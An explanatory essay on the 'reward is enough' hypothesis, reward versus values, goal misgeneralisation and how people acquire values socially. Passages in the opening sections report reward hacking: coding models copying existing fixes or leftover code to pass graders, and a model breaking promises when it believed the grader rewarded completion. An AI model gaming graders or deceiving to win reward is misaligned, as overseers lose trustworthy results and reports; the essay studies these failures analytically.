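# Whether a single reward could produce human-like intelligence, and whether it could give an AI good values

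## Rewards, values and the two questions

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. The AI laboratory DeepMind used it to build programs that beat the best human players at Go and StarCraft, and AI companies now use it to train language models to write code and carry out long tasks. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that an agent that maximises one reward in a rich enough environment would develop perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that people call intelligence. Critics reply that humans get their values from one another, and that developers should not try to give an AI good values by searching for the correct reward to maximise.

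The two sides are partly addressing different questions, one about how intelligence arises and the other about what an intelligent system would care about. Distinguishing these questions requires a few technical terms.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The theory divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making part as the agent, so a robot's arms and cameras belong to its environment, as do any people it meets.

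An agent and its environment interact in a loop. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, which affects the environment, and the environment then produces a new observation and a reward. The reward is a single number, and the reward function is the rule that sets it for each situation and action. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, the reward was 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. For a kitchen robot, an example from the 2021 paper, the reward might be a measure of cleanliness from a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. When a language model works on a programming task, the observation is the request and any files the model has opened, the action is the text it writes or the command it runs, and the reward usually comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the result.

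The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and learning changes this rule. Roughly, the agent tries an action, and the learning algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations if the outcome was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse. The agent also has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, or it would never find anything better than its first habits.

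An agent that always took the largest immediate reward would often do badly, because a poor step now can open the way to a good one later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, the return from that step is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

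where $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the kitchen robot can either wipe one plate and stop, which earns 5 immediately, or clean the whole kitchen, which takes three steps and earns 0, then 0, then 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from cleaning the kitchen is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is more than the 5 for the plate. With a discount factor of 0.5, the return is only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the robot does better to wipe the plate and stop. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the designer must separately decide how patient the agent should be.

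An agent cannot know its return in advance, so most methods have it learn an estimate of it, called the value function. For a robot that has learned to do the whole job, with a discount factor of 0.9, an accurate estimate is 8.1 before it starts, 9 after the first step and 10 after the second. Up to that point, the robot has received no reward.

### What an agent receives, expects and cares about

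Reinforcement learning textbooks call these estimates "values", which invites confusion with the ordinary sense of the word. Ordinarily, values are the things a person or an AI cares about for their own sake and acts on across situations. A robot with an excellent value function can forecast how much reward a dirty kitchen will yield, but that doesn't mean it cares about clean kitchens or about reward.

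*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives an example that separates reward, value function and values. A trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press delivers a reward. The robot's value function, if it has one, is a forecast of future rewards. What the robot cares about is separate from both, and the button presses do not determine it. Training might have given it the aim of getting rubbish into bins, getting the button pressed, or just clearing whatever is in front of its camera. While the trainer is watching and pressing correctly, a robot with any of these aims behaves in much the same way.

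Turner thinks an agent need not end up wanting reward just because its training maximises reward, though many people assume it must. In his view, reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it. If the robot was tracking rubbish when the reward came, then rubbish-tracking gets stronger, even if the robot never thought about the button. Similarly, someone who eats pizza with friends gets a burst of reward in the brain, which mostly reinforces thoughts about friends and the nearby pizza shop. The essay calls an agent that does end up wanting reward a "reward optimizer", which it defines as an agent that reliably picks reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward.

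Turner had not analysed language models, and this gap matters because a language model has read a great deal about rewards and graders before its reward training begins. The evidence from language models points at least partly the other way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that a late training version of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when they had led it to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. Finding out what a trained agent cares about therefore requires testing, because neither the reward function nor good behaviour in training is a safe guide to it.

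### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for programming and other tasks, describes a typical case in which some models that were supposed to repair or write software found a finished version already on the machine. On one task from Django, a widely used web framework, the model searched the project's record of past changes, retrieved the official fix, changed the faulty function and checked the result. Other models copied the code they needed from leftover folders. A grader that only runs tests on the final code cannot penalize this. In response, the developers deleted the histories and spare copies and protected the test files from tampering.

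Goal misgeneralisation means learning an aim that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

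The reward function in CoinRun was correctly specified, since it rewarded the agent only for collecting coins. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of research on AI systems escaping human control, distinguishes reward hacking, which exploits a badly specified reward, from goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even when the specification is correct. The two failures also differ in how much reward the system gets. A coding model that copies the answer gets a high reward without doing what its designer wanted, while the CoinRun agent in a rearranged level gets a low reward and keeps behaving the same way.

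The problem was easy to fix in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to learn to seek them anywhere. But the researchers already knew which two aims the training had to distinguish, whereas nobody has a list of the aims that an agent working in offices or on the open internet might learn.

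Langosco and colleagues also compare their agents with humans. Evolution selects for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. If the comparison is right, it is hard to treat misgeneralisation purely as a defect, because much of what people would like an AI to value arose in humans as a departure from what selection favoured.

### The two questions

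Could maximising one reward produce human-like intelligence? And if it did, would the result have values that people could accept?

Investors are spending heavily on the question about intelligence. Silver has left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment ever, at a valuation of $5 billion.

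Even if the company succeeded completely, that would settle little about values, as an example from the 2021 paper shows. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do this very well, they suggest, it might have to classify pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machines for the purpose and build a corporation. They offer the example in support of their hypothesis because it suggests that even a trivial reward could produce a wide range of abilities in a complex world.

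If all of this is right, the pebble collector is highly intelligent, but its reward function gives no weight to people. It persuades them because persuasion brings in pebbles, and if deception brought in more, the reward would favour deception. A beach that a town enjoys counts only as a source of pebbles. The agent's abilities don't settle whether anyone should want it around. Silver and colleagues themselves describe the power of a reward to produce intelligence as often "orthogonal to the goal", meaning that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. The abilities are therefore poor evidence about the goal.

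A designer who chooses a better goal than pebbles still has two separate problems to solve. The reward function has to capture what people want, with no easy way to score well without achieving it, and the agent has to acquire the aim that the reward function describes, which didn't happen in CoinRun. Greater capability solves neither problem, and Langosco and colleagues argue that it makes failure more dangerous, since an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about far worse states than one that acts incompetently.

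The question about values would remain even if reward alone were too weak to produce general intelligence. Developers already combine reward training with imitation of enormous amounts of human text, and a system trained both ways also has aims of some kind.

Sutton's earlier reward hypothesis is related to both questions but separate from them. It holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from their own reward-is-enough hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that arise in pursuit of any one such goal. The pebble collector illustrates their hypothesis even if some human goals cannot be expressed as a single number.

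### The phrase "universal reward function"

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) use simulations to study how a learner might keep to a caregiver's standards after the caregiver has gone. Their introduction describes the programme of Silver and colleagues as a quest for "a universal reward function" that generates the full range of human-like intelligent behaviour. They instead aim to study how values might come from social and cultural learning.

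This describes the 2021 paper a little loosely. Silver and colleagues expect the emergence of intelligence to be quite robust to the choice of reward, which is why a reward for collecting pebbles would do. The universal part of their proposal is maximising some reward, not a particular reward function. The contrast also mixes the two questions, because one half is about where intelligent behaviour comes from and the other is about where values come from. A person could consistently accept both halves and hold that reward produces the abilities while other people supply the values.

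The phrase is more convincing as a warning about values. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that societies differ widely in what their members find rewarding. Some encourage curiosity in children, for example, while others see it as a vice to restrain. Anyone who wrote a single reward function for human values would have to take a side on these differences or find a formula that somehow covers them all.

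People have taken three positions on these questions. Silver and colleagues hold that maximising one reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce every ability we call intelligence. Those who stress social learning hold that people learn their values from other people, in a world with no single score, and that searching for one reward function is therefore the wrong way to give an AI values. A third position is that social learning depends on inborn rewards, such as pleasure in another person's approval, so a designer who wants an AI to learn from people must still decide what it will find rewarding at the outset. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner partly agree with this third position. They grant that acquiring values takes some innate motivation, and the learner in their simulations treats a caregiver's approval as reward from the first step.

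## The case that one reward is enough for intelligence

Researchers have usually studied the abilities that make up intelligence one at a time, with a separate objective for each. A vision system learns to label objects in photographs, for example, while a language system learns to parse sentences. Silver and colleagues propose that a single general objective, maximising reward, could account for all of these abilities.

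"Reward is Enough" argues that the natural world is so complicated that an animal needs many different abilities to achieve almost any goal in it. It concludes that an agent that gets a lot of reward in such a world must have those abilities, even though nobody rewarded it for any of them in particular.

The main example is a squirrel whose only reward is being less hungry. To get that reward, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose places to store them, remember those places, and bluff when other animals might steal the nuts. Similarly, a robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean has to recognise a dirty fork in a cluttered sink, pick it up, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess.

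Silver and colleagues think that pursuing a single reward explains why an ability exists, which a separate objective for each ability doesn't. A vision system distinguishes crocodiles from logs because a researcher chose that task, but an animal does it to avoid being eaten. The animal's situation also determines how much a mistake matters, since confusing a crocodile with a log has different consequences for a swimmer and a walker. And abilities that develop in pursuit of one goal already work together, whereas engineers have to find a way to combine abilities they build separately.

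"Reward is Enough" applies the same reasoning to learning. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, so some knowledge has to be innate. But an early human might have been born among glaciers and polar bears or on a savannah with lions, and no brain could start with the knowledge for every life it might lead. On this view, an agent needs general intelligence when it keeps facing different problems over one long life. Even a robot rewarded only for battery life could face a huge variety of problems.

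### Many rewards would do

Silver and colleagues argue that many different rewards could lead to intelligence. A squirrel rewarded for surviving longer, feeling less pain or having more offspring would need much the same abilities as one rewarded for a full stomach. They offer the pebble collector as an extreme case, in reply to people who think that only a carefully constructed reward could lead to general intelligence.

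Silver and colleagues hypothesise that grammar should appear in an agent rewarded for something else, such as food, because an agent that can talk to people gets more to eat. They consider this "much stronger" than the truism that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving a point for every grammatical sentence.

### Other people as part of the environment

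Everything outside the decision-making agent counts as its environment, so the agent learns about people the same way it learns about doors. Silver and colleagues say that a person whose behaviour depends on past dealings is, for the agent, like a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt. An agent that can predict and influence people will usually get more reward, so an environment that includes people favours social intelligence.

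Game theorists often describe social intelligence as finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Silver and colleagues think a reward maximiser can do better by taking advantage of real opponents' mistakes. If it can't tell what kind of opponent it faces, it has to hedge, and it may need to act partly at random so that nobody can exploit it.

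"Reward Is Enough" treats language as another way of influencing people. An agent that understands a warning can avoid harm, and one that can negotiate may get more food. The paper acknowledges how much language models had already achieved by predicting text, but questions whether prediction is sufficient for the full range of human language. People speak for a purpose, such as making a sale, and no existing collection of text contains the best words for controlling a new disease or calming a rival who has a new grievance.

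Silver and colleagues speculate that reward could also drive the kind of imitation that babies do, since watching others is a quick way to learn. AI developers often train a system to copy a detailed record of an expert's actions, but a baby watching its mother has no such record. It has to work out how her body corresponds to its own, which behaviour to copy and which to avoid. It might copy her choice of food, for example, and not the movements of her muscles.

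Their account therefore allows for social learning, but only as a means of getting reward. The baby copies its mother because copying brings reward, and the account doesn't require it to adopt her standards as its own.

### An interpretation and a prediction

According to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, intelligence can be understood as a set of abilities that serve the maximisation of reward. The hypothesis applies to any agent, however it became good at getting reward. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that, in practice, a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a complex environment will acquire these abilities. If the conjecture is right, they say, it offers a complete path to artificial general intelligence.

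Someone could accept the hypothesis and reject the conjecture, because an ability can be useful and still be too hard to learn. A pebble collector would benefit from founding a corporation, but an agent that tries actions more or less at random will almost never found one, so it gets no reward from which to learn how. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee sample efficiency, which concerns how much experience an agent needs to learn. They accept that progress depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into it, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

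"Reward is Enough" answers the worry that a single number at each step carries too little information to learn from. Besides the reward, the agent can learn from everything it observes. Its value function turns rare rewards into frequent estimates of progress, and it can learn to predict its surroundings and plan with those predictions. These methods speed up learning, but whether they speed it up enough is an empirical question. In 2021 the evidence consisted of AlphaZero and other systems that played games or gripped objects, all in settings far narrower than the natural world.

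Sutton is still pursuing the conjecture. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports a July 2026 talk in which he said that an agent should develop as a baby does, from actions, observations and reward alone, without human discoveries built in. In his proposed design, OaK ("options and knowledge"), the agent sets its own subproblems and learns a skill for each feature of the world that it might try to bring about. Sutton conceded that nobody can build this yet and that general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. He has left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, to start a laboratory. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes its aim as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

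### Prediction, imitation and evolution

Silver and colleagues also argue that learning to predict observations isn't enough for intelligence, because a prediction doesn't tell an agent what to do. Supervised learning from human examples does produce actions, but mostly ones that people already know. They see the same limit in learning from any fixed set of data. A huge record of squirrels collecting nuts probably won't show how to build a nut harvester, but an agent that acts in the world can try things missing from the record and find out whether they work.

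Proponents of this view count evolution as an example of it, with reproductive success as the reward. Evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, and learning from rewards generated inside the brain may explain how it develops into an adult brain.

The argument about prediction shows that an intelligent agent needs some basis for choosing between actions, but not that it has to learn mostly from reward. An agent could get nearly all its knowledge by predicting text and learn from reward only how to use it, which is roughly how developers now train language models. The success of these models is weak evidence for the conjecture, because it doesn't show how capable they would have become through reward alone.

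### Is the hypothesis empty?

Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the proposal "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and they measure success by reward. Their claim that maximising reward produces intelligence then means that achieving goals produces the ability to achieve goals. Roitblat compares this to the student in Molière's play who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

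The best reply is that the hypothesis is about particular abilities, such as memory and language, which researchers can identify without mentioning reward. Agents might turn out to get plenty of reward in rich environments without these abilities. The question of whether success requires a given ability has an answer, and mathematicians have found part of it for one ability.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as $n$ subgoals. They assumed that an agent achieves every such goal with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. They then proved that anyone who can query the agent's choices can recover a model of its environment. The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which alternative it pursues, since a competent agent will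 go for the one that is more likely to succeed. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and $\hat{P}$ is the recovered estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 and an agent performs as well as possible ($\delta = 0$). If the agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals, the estimate of that probability is within 0.1 of the truth, and with 201 subgoals it is within 0.05. An agent can't be this good at long tasks unless its policy contains accurate information about how the world works. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of the world.

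Silver and colleagues need this sort of result, but it concerns an agent with many goals, and the pebble collector has only one. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) deals with a single reward. It shows that if someone starts out knowing nothing about an environment with $n$ situations and $m$ possible actions, learning the best policy gives them exactly $n \log m$ bits of information about it. In an environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues used in their experiments, that is about 46 bits, while a full description would take 1,900 separate probabilities. So the best policy for one reward may reveal little about the world.

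The amount of information is the same for every reward that differs between at least two situations. This fits the claim that the choice of reward matters little, although Harwood and colleagues don't show that different rewards require the same knowledge. Their proof also assumes an agent that sees everything, remembers nothing and acts perfectly.

To get from one reward to broad abilities, Silver and colleagues also need the premise that pursuing one reward in a world as rich as ours means achieving many different subgoals. In other words, the pebble collector has to become something like the many-goal agent that Richens and colleagues describe. The premise seems plausible to me for an ambitious pebble collector, and it could be false, so the argument isn't circular.

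The charge that the hypothesis is empty has more force for people and animals, because nobody knows in advance what their reward is. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that a typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, and that a typical criminal earns less over a lifetime than legal work would bring. A defender can answer that income isn't the reward and that innovators also want fulfilment. Glukhov replies that anyone who keeps adding rewards until they explain the behaviour can no longer say what people are maximising. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds a similar obstacle to comparing people with machines. An AI may play a puzzle game purely for the score while a person gives up points for enjoyment, and nobody can measure score and enjoyment on one scale.

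An ability can also be a by-product, so finding it in a successful animal doesn't prove that it helped the animal succeed. Roitblat borrows an analogy from the biologists Gould and Lewontin, who noted that the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice exist only because arches leave gaps where they meet.

Artificial agents avoid much of this difficulty because their designers write down the reward before training starts, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the behaviour. That makes the practical conjecture easier to test than the hypothesis. Even then, good behaviour may not show what goes on inside the agent. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) leaves for future work whether reward produces the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

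### How much the environment explains

Silver and colleagues themselves say that changing the reward often has little effect on an agent's abilities, while changing the environment can have a large one. In a small room with pebbles, the pebble collector would need almost no intelligence. This suggests that the environment explains most of an agent's abilities. McGill University lecture slides on the paper give "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a title that might be better.

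Silver and colleagues can accept most of this, since their hypothesis always concerned an agent acting in an environment. Reward gives the agent a reason to act. A stone needs no abilities, even in a rich environment, because nothing that happens counts as success or failure for it. But the reward's role is then quite modest, because almost any reward would work.

A rich world doesn't guarantee intelligence either. Glukhov observes that plants make up more of the Earth's biomass than any other type of organism, and they reproduce successfully without brains. Silver and colleagues could answer that a plant has few actions to choose from, and that on their definitions its body is part of its environment. They could also say that doing well is not the same as maximising reward. Both answers are fair, but they make a world's richness depend on the agent's body and the standard of success, and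 the 2021 paper contains no measure of richness.

Glukhov also stresses that abilities use up resources. Web-building spiders see poorly but sense vibrations very well, and better eyesight might not help them enough to justify the resources it would need. Glukhov argues that weighing such trade-offs turns the general objective back into a specialised one. A natural reply is that these demands can affect the same reward, because an animal whose eyes use more energy needs more food. Whether one number can represent every such trade-off is a separate dispute.

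According to the McGill slides, the natural world is rich enough for the hypothesis, but most environments that reinforcement learning researchers use are not. An environment rich enough to produce human-like intelligence may have to include people. Silver and colleagues list friends, teachers, tools and libraries among the things that shape a human's abilities, though they expect some form of sophisticated intelligence to develop whatever the culture.

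### Selecting and creating

Roitblat's other main objection is that reward can only select from what is already there. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. Roitblat argues that much of AlphaZero's intelligence came from its designers, who gave it the rules of the game, a way of representing the board and a method for searching possible moves.

The 2021 paper accepts, however, that agents may need innate knowledge, which evolution or a designer can provide. A reader who commented on Roitblat's essay adds that selection for survival shaped those inherited structures. Simple actions also combine into new ones, so a designer who lets an agent type letters hasn't supplied the programs it might write.

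The remaining part of the objection is a search problem, since the agent has to find good combinations among an enormous number of bad ones. This counts against the conjecture. Silver and colleagues predict success for a "powerful" learner, and reward alone doesn't make an agent powerful.

Glukhov also distinguishes optimisation from invention, using the example of sending a message over a noisy channel. Gradual improvement might lead to repeating the message, much as overlapping cells in the eye send partly the same signal. Glukhov can't imagine it leading to block codes, which add a short summary that lets the receiver repair errors. But people invented block codes, and if evolution counts as maximising reward, maximising reward eventually produced those people. Glukhov rejects that description of evolution, because most genetic variation is neutral and the process has no goal. If that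 is right, evolution would not support the hypothesis, but a trained agent might still be able to invent.

### The kitchen robot's shortcut

Silver and colleagues write that a robot which maximises cleanliness must develop perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that make up intelligence. Glukhov disagrees, because the robot could instead destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a designer has to impose constraints, and a more capable robot needs more of them. Glukhov concludes that the person who writes the constraints contributes intelligence that the reward doesn't supply.

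This objection only partly undermines the claim about intelligence. A robot that could do all that would be alarmingly capable, so the example mainly shows that a capable agent can have terrible aims. But shortcuts can also reduce the abilities an agent needs. A robot that locks the kitchen door keeps the room clean without understanding children or conversation. The abilities a reward produces therefore depend on the easiest way to score well, and a designer who blocks shortcuts helps produce the intelligence.

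Silver and colleagues say very little about whether the resulting aims would be good. They say people can supply the reward, through feedback or inspection, when a goal is too vague to write down. They don't discuss what happens if the agent learns to satisfy the inspector without doing the job, or what limits it should respect. They give bluffing, hiding information and exploiting other people's mistakes as examples of social intelligence, without saying whether anyone would want an AI to do these things.

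## The case that people learn their values from one another

In Silver and colleagues' account, a baby copies its mother because copying is a quick way to get reward. Many psychologists and anthropologists think children learn from the people around them what to want, as well as how to get what they already want, and that what they learn to want depends on where they grow up.

### Fair offers and hard work

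Some of the best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would settle on the smallest possible offer. University students don't play this way, but students everywhere have a lot in common. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues therefore ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. The sum was worth one or two days' local wages, and most players did not know who their partner was.

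The average offer ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. In industrial societies it is usually about 44%. Rejection rates also varied widely. People in industrial societies reject roughly half of all offers below 20% of the stake. The Tsimane of Bolivia rejected none of their 70 offers, though nearly half were for 30% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half the stake about as often as low ones.

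Local customs help explain much of this. In the New Guinea societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt and in a subordinate position, so people often refuse such gifts. Ache hunters in Paraguay leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find and share out, and 94% of Ache players offered more than 40%. The Hadza of Tanzania also share meat, but many hunters avoid sharing when they can and do it mainly for fear of gossip and ostracism. Hadza players made low offers and rejected about a quarter of those they received. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players asked themselves what familiar situation the game was like, then did what they would do in that situation.

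Differences in what players expected, rather than in what they wanted, may explain the offers made by the Hadza, which came close to the ones that would have earned them the most money, given how often other Hadza rejected low offers. This explanation fits the Tsimane less well. Some of them also played the dictator game, a version in which the second player has no say and the first can safely keep everything. Nobody kept everything, and the average gift was 32%.

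The physical surroundings are harder to rule out as an explanation. Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much they gain from working together and by how much they rely on markets. The two rankings explained 68% of the variance in average offers between groups, while a player's sex, age and relative wealth explained almost nothing. The result shows that the group matters more than the individual, but the groups differ partly in where they live. The Lamelara, for example, hunt whales at sea in canoes with crews of a dozen or more, and they have to agree on how to divide the catch.

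A second study, *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006), looked at punishment among 1,762 adults from 15 populations. In one of its games, a third player watched the first divide money with the second, and could give up some of their own money to make the first player lose three times as much. In every population some people paid to punish, and more did so as the division became more unequal. But the amount of punishment varied greatly between populations, and people gave more generously where punishment was more common. So the willingness to punish unfairness may be part of human nature, while its strength depends on where someone grows up.

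The clearest evidence that surroundings alone don't explain people's values comes from research on money and effort. In *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures* (2024), Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues compared how hard people worked for extra pay and for psychological incentives, such as competing with others or helping them. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The advantage of money was larger in the United States and Britain than in China, India, Mexico and South Africa, although one might expect money to matter more to poorer people. The researchers then randomly gave bilingual Facebook users in India instructions in Hindi or English. Money raised effort above the psychological incentive by 27% in Hindi and by 52% in English. Both groups lived in the same country and had similar incomes, so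 the difference must come from what the language brought to mind. The experiment doesn't show how people acquired the two attitudes to money, but it seems unlikely that the climate or the food supply taught them a different one for each language.

### A world with no single score

People's surroundings also leave open many of the goals they could pursue. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a video game, a very narrow world that often has a score. Some players go for the highest score. Others try to finish as fast as possible, explore every corner, look for flaws in the program or invent their own games inside it. The program allows all of these and doesn't make any of them the right way to play.

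Most of life is more open-ended than a video game. People need food and shelter, but once they have them, nothing in the physical world determines whether they should pursue money, knowledge, fame or a place in the afterlife. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner think communities largely decide how much such goals matter. For example, players who race to finish a game usually belong to a group that keeps records and admires the people who break them.

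The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman raise a different objection to fixed goals in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that aiming directly at an ambitious goal often prevents people from reaching it, because the steps that lead there don't resemble it. Nobody developed vacuum tubes to build a computer, but the first electronic computers needed them. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to find its way out of a maze full of dead ends. The robot got out in 3 of 40 attempts when they selected the programs that brought it closest to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when they ignored the exit and selected programs that took it somewhere new.

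This experiment is evidence against rewarding an agent for apparent progress, but much weaker evidence against reward in general. The search still favored high scores on a measure of novelty, and an agent could receive that score as an intrinsic reward, one generated inside the agent. Silver and colleagues could also say that an agent that looked far enough ahead would explore dead ends for the sake of later reward. The video game is a bigger problem for anyone looking for the correct reward function, because the players disagree about what counts as doing well, and better exploration won't settle that. The game shows that the environment doesn't fully determine people's goals. They could get the rest from each other, but the game doesn't prove that they do, since a player might explore every corner out of private curiosity.

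### When nobody is watching

Other people can influence behaviour in a shallow way, by rewarding and punishing it while they are present. A deeper kind of influence, which psychologists call internalisation, is coming to treat other people's standards as one's own, so that they guide behaviour when nobody is watching. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha is staying overnight with an old friend and looks along the shelves of the spare room for something to read. She passes over her friend's diaries without a thought and picks a dull collection of short stories, though the diaries would interest her far more and she would almost certainly get away with reading them.

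Psychologists long debated which kind of discipline best leads children to adopt their parents' values. Many concluded that reasoning with a child works better than threats and force. In a 1994 review, *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued that the method matters less than how the child interprets and responds to it. The child must first perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. Acceptance is more likely if the child thinks the parent's response is fair, wants to please the parent, and feels that the standard is partly their own idea.

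Suppose a boy hits his sister and his father takes away his dessert. The boy might conclude that he shouldn't hurt people, that hitting means losing dessert, or that he should hit her when his father is out. The punishment is the same in each case, so its size can't explain which lesson he learns. Grusec and Goodnow proposed a framework rather than reporting an experiment, but it explains why a heavier penalty can produce more obedience and less internalisation. A child who behaves only because of the penalty has no reason to think the standard is his own.

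An animal that absorbs its neighbours' standards can end up sharing food or risking its life for non-relatives, so it may seem strange that evolution would produce one. Herbert Gintis, an economist, offered an explanation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003). In his mathematical model, one gene gives its carriers the capacity to internalise norms. The gene spreads because most of what parents teach, such as keeping clean, working hard and planning ahead, is good for the child. Carriers can't easily pick out the norms that benefit them, because the capacity works on whatever their elders teach. Norms that disadvantage the individual can therefore "hitchhike" on the useful ones.

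Suppose a child absorbs ten norms. Nine of them each add 2% to the number of children she will raise, and the tenth, which tells her to help strangers, takes away 5%. She comes out about 13% ahead of someone who can't absorb norms at all. The result would be the same if the tenth norm were pointless or cruel but reduced the number by the same amount. To explain why norms that put the individual at a disadvantage more often help the group, Gintis adds competition between groups, in which those with helpful norms do better. His model shows that a capacity to internalise norms could evolve this way, but not that it did, and it simplifies by assigning the capacity to one gene. If he is broadly right, though, people evolved a readiness to acquire values, and much of the content of those values comes from their elders.

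### Praise as a message

Parents and teachers give many rewards and punishments, and psychologists have often assumed that social learning is ordinary reinforcement learning with people supplying the reward. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) questioned this assumption in *Social is special*. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) then found a way to test it in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

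Their test relies on a weakness of learners that simply maximise reward. Imagine an owner who wants her dog to walk up a path and into the house. She gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction, to show that it is doing well. A dog that understands this will go inside. A dog that only wants biscuits will notice that it can step back, step forward again and get another biscuit. Say each biscuit is worth 1, a backward step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. When the dog is one step from the door, going in earns a single biscuit and ends the lesson, for a return of 1. Pacing back and forth for ever earns

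$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots \approx 4.7$$

so the dog never goes in. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, meaning a route that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain. A teacher can remove the cycle by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by punishing backward steps heavily enough to cancel the gain.

In the first experiment, 39 adults taught cartoon dogs on a nine-square grid that had a garden the dogs had to avoid and a path leading to a house. They saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Of the 39 teachers, 36 gave feedback that contained a positive reward cycle, a loop that brought the dog back to where it started with a net gain. One such loop took the dog up the path, through the forbidden garden and back to the start, for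 an average net reward of 1.2. Ignorance of how dogs add up rewards and punishments doesn't explain the garden loops, because Ho and colleagues also asked the teachers whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of scolding and treats to nothing at all, and counted those loops only if a teacher's own answers implied that the dog would come out ahead.

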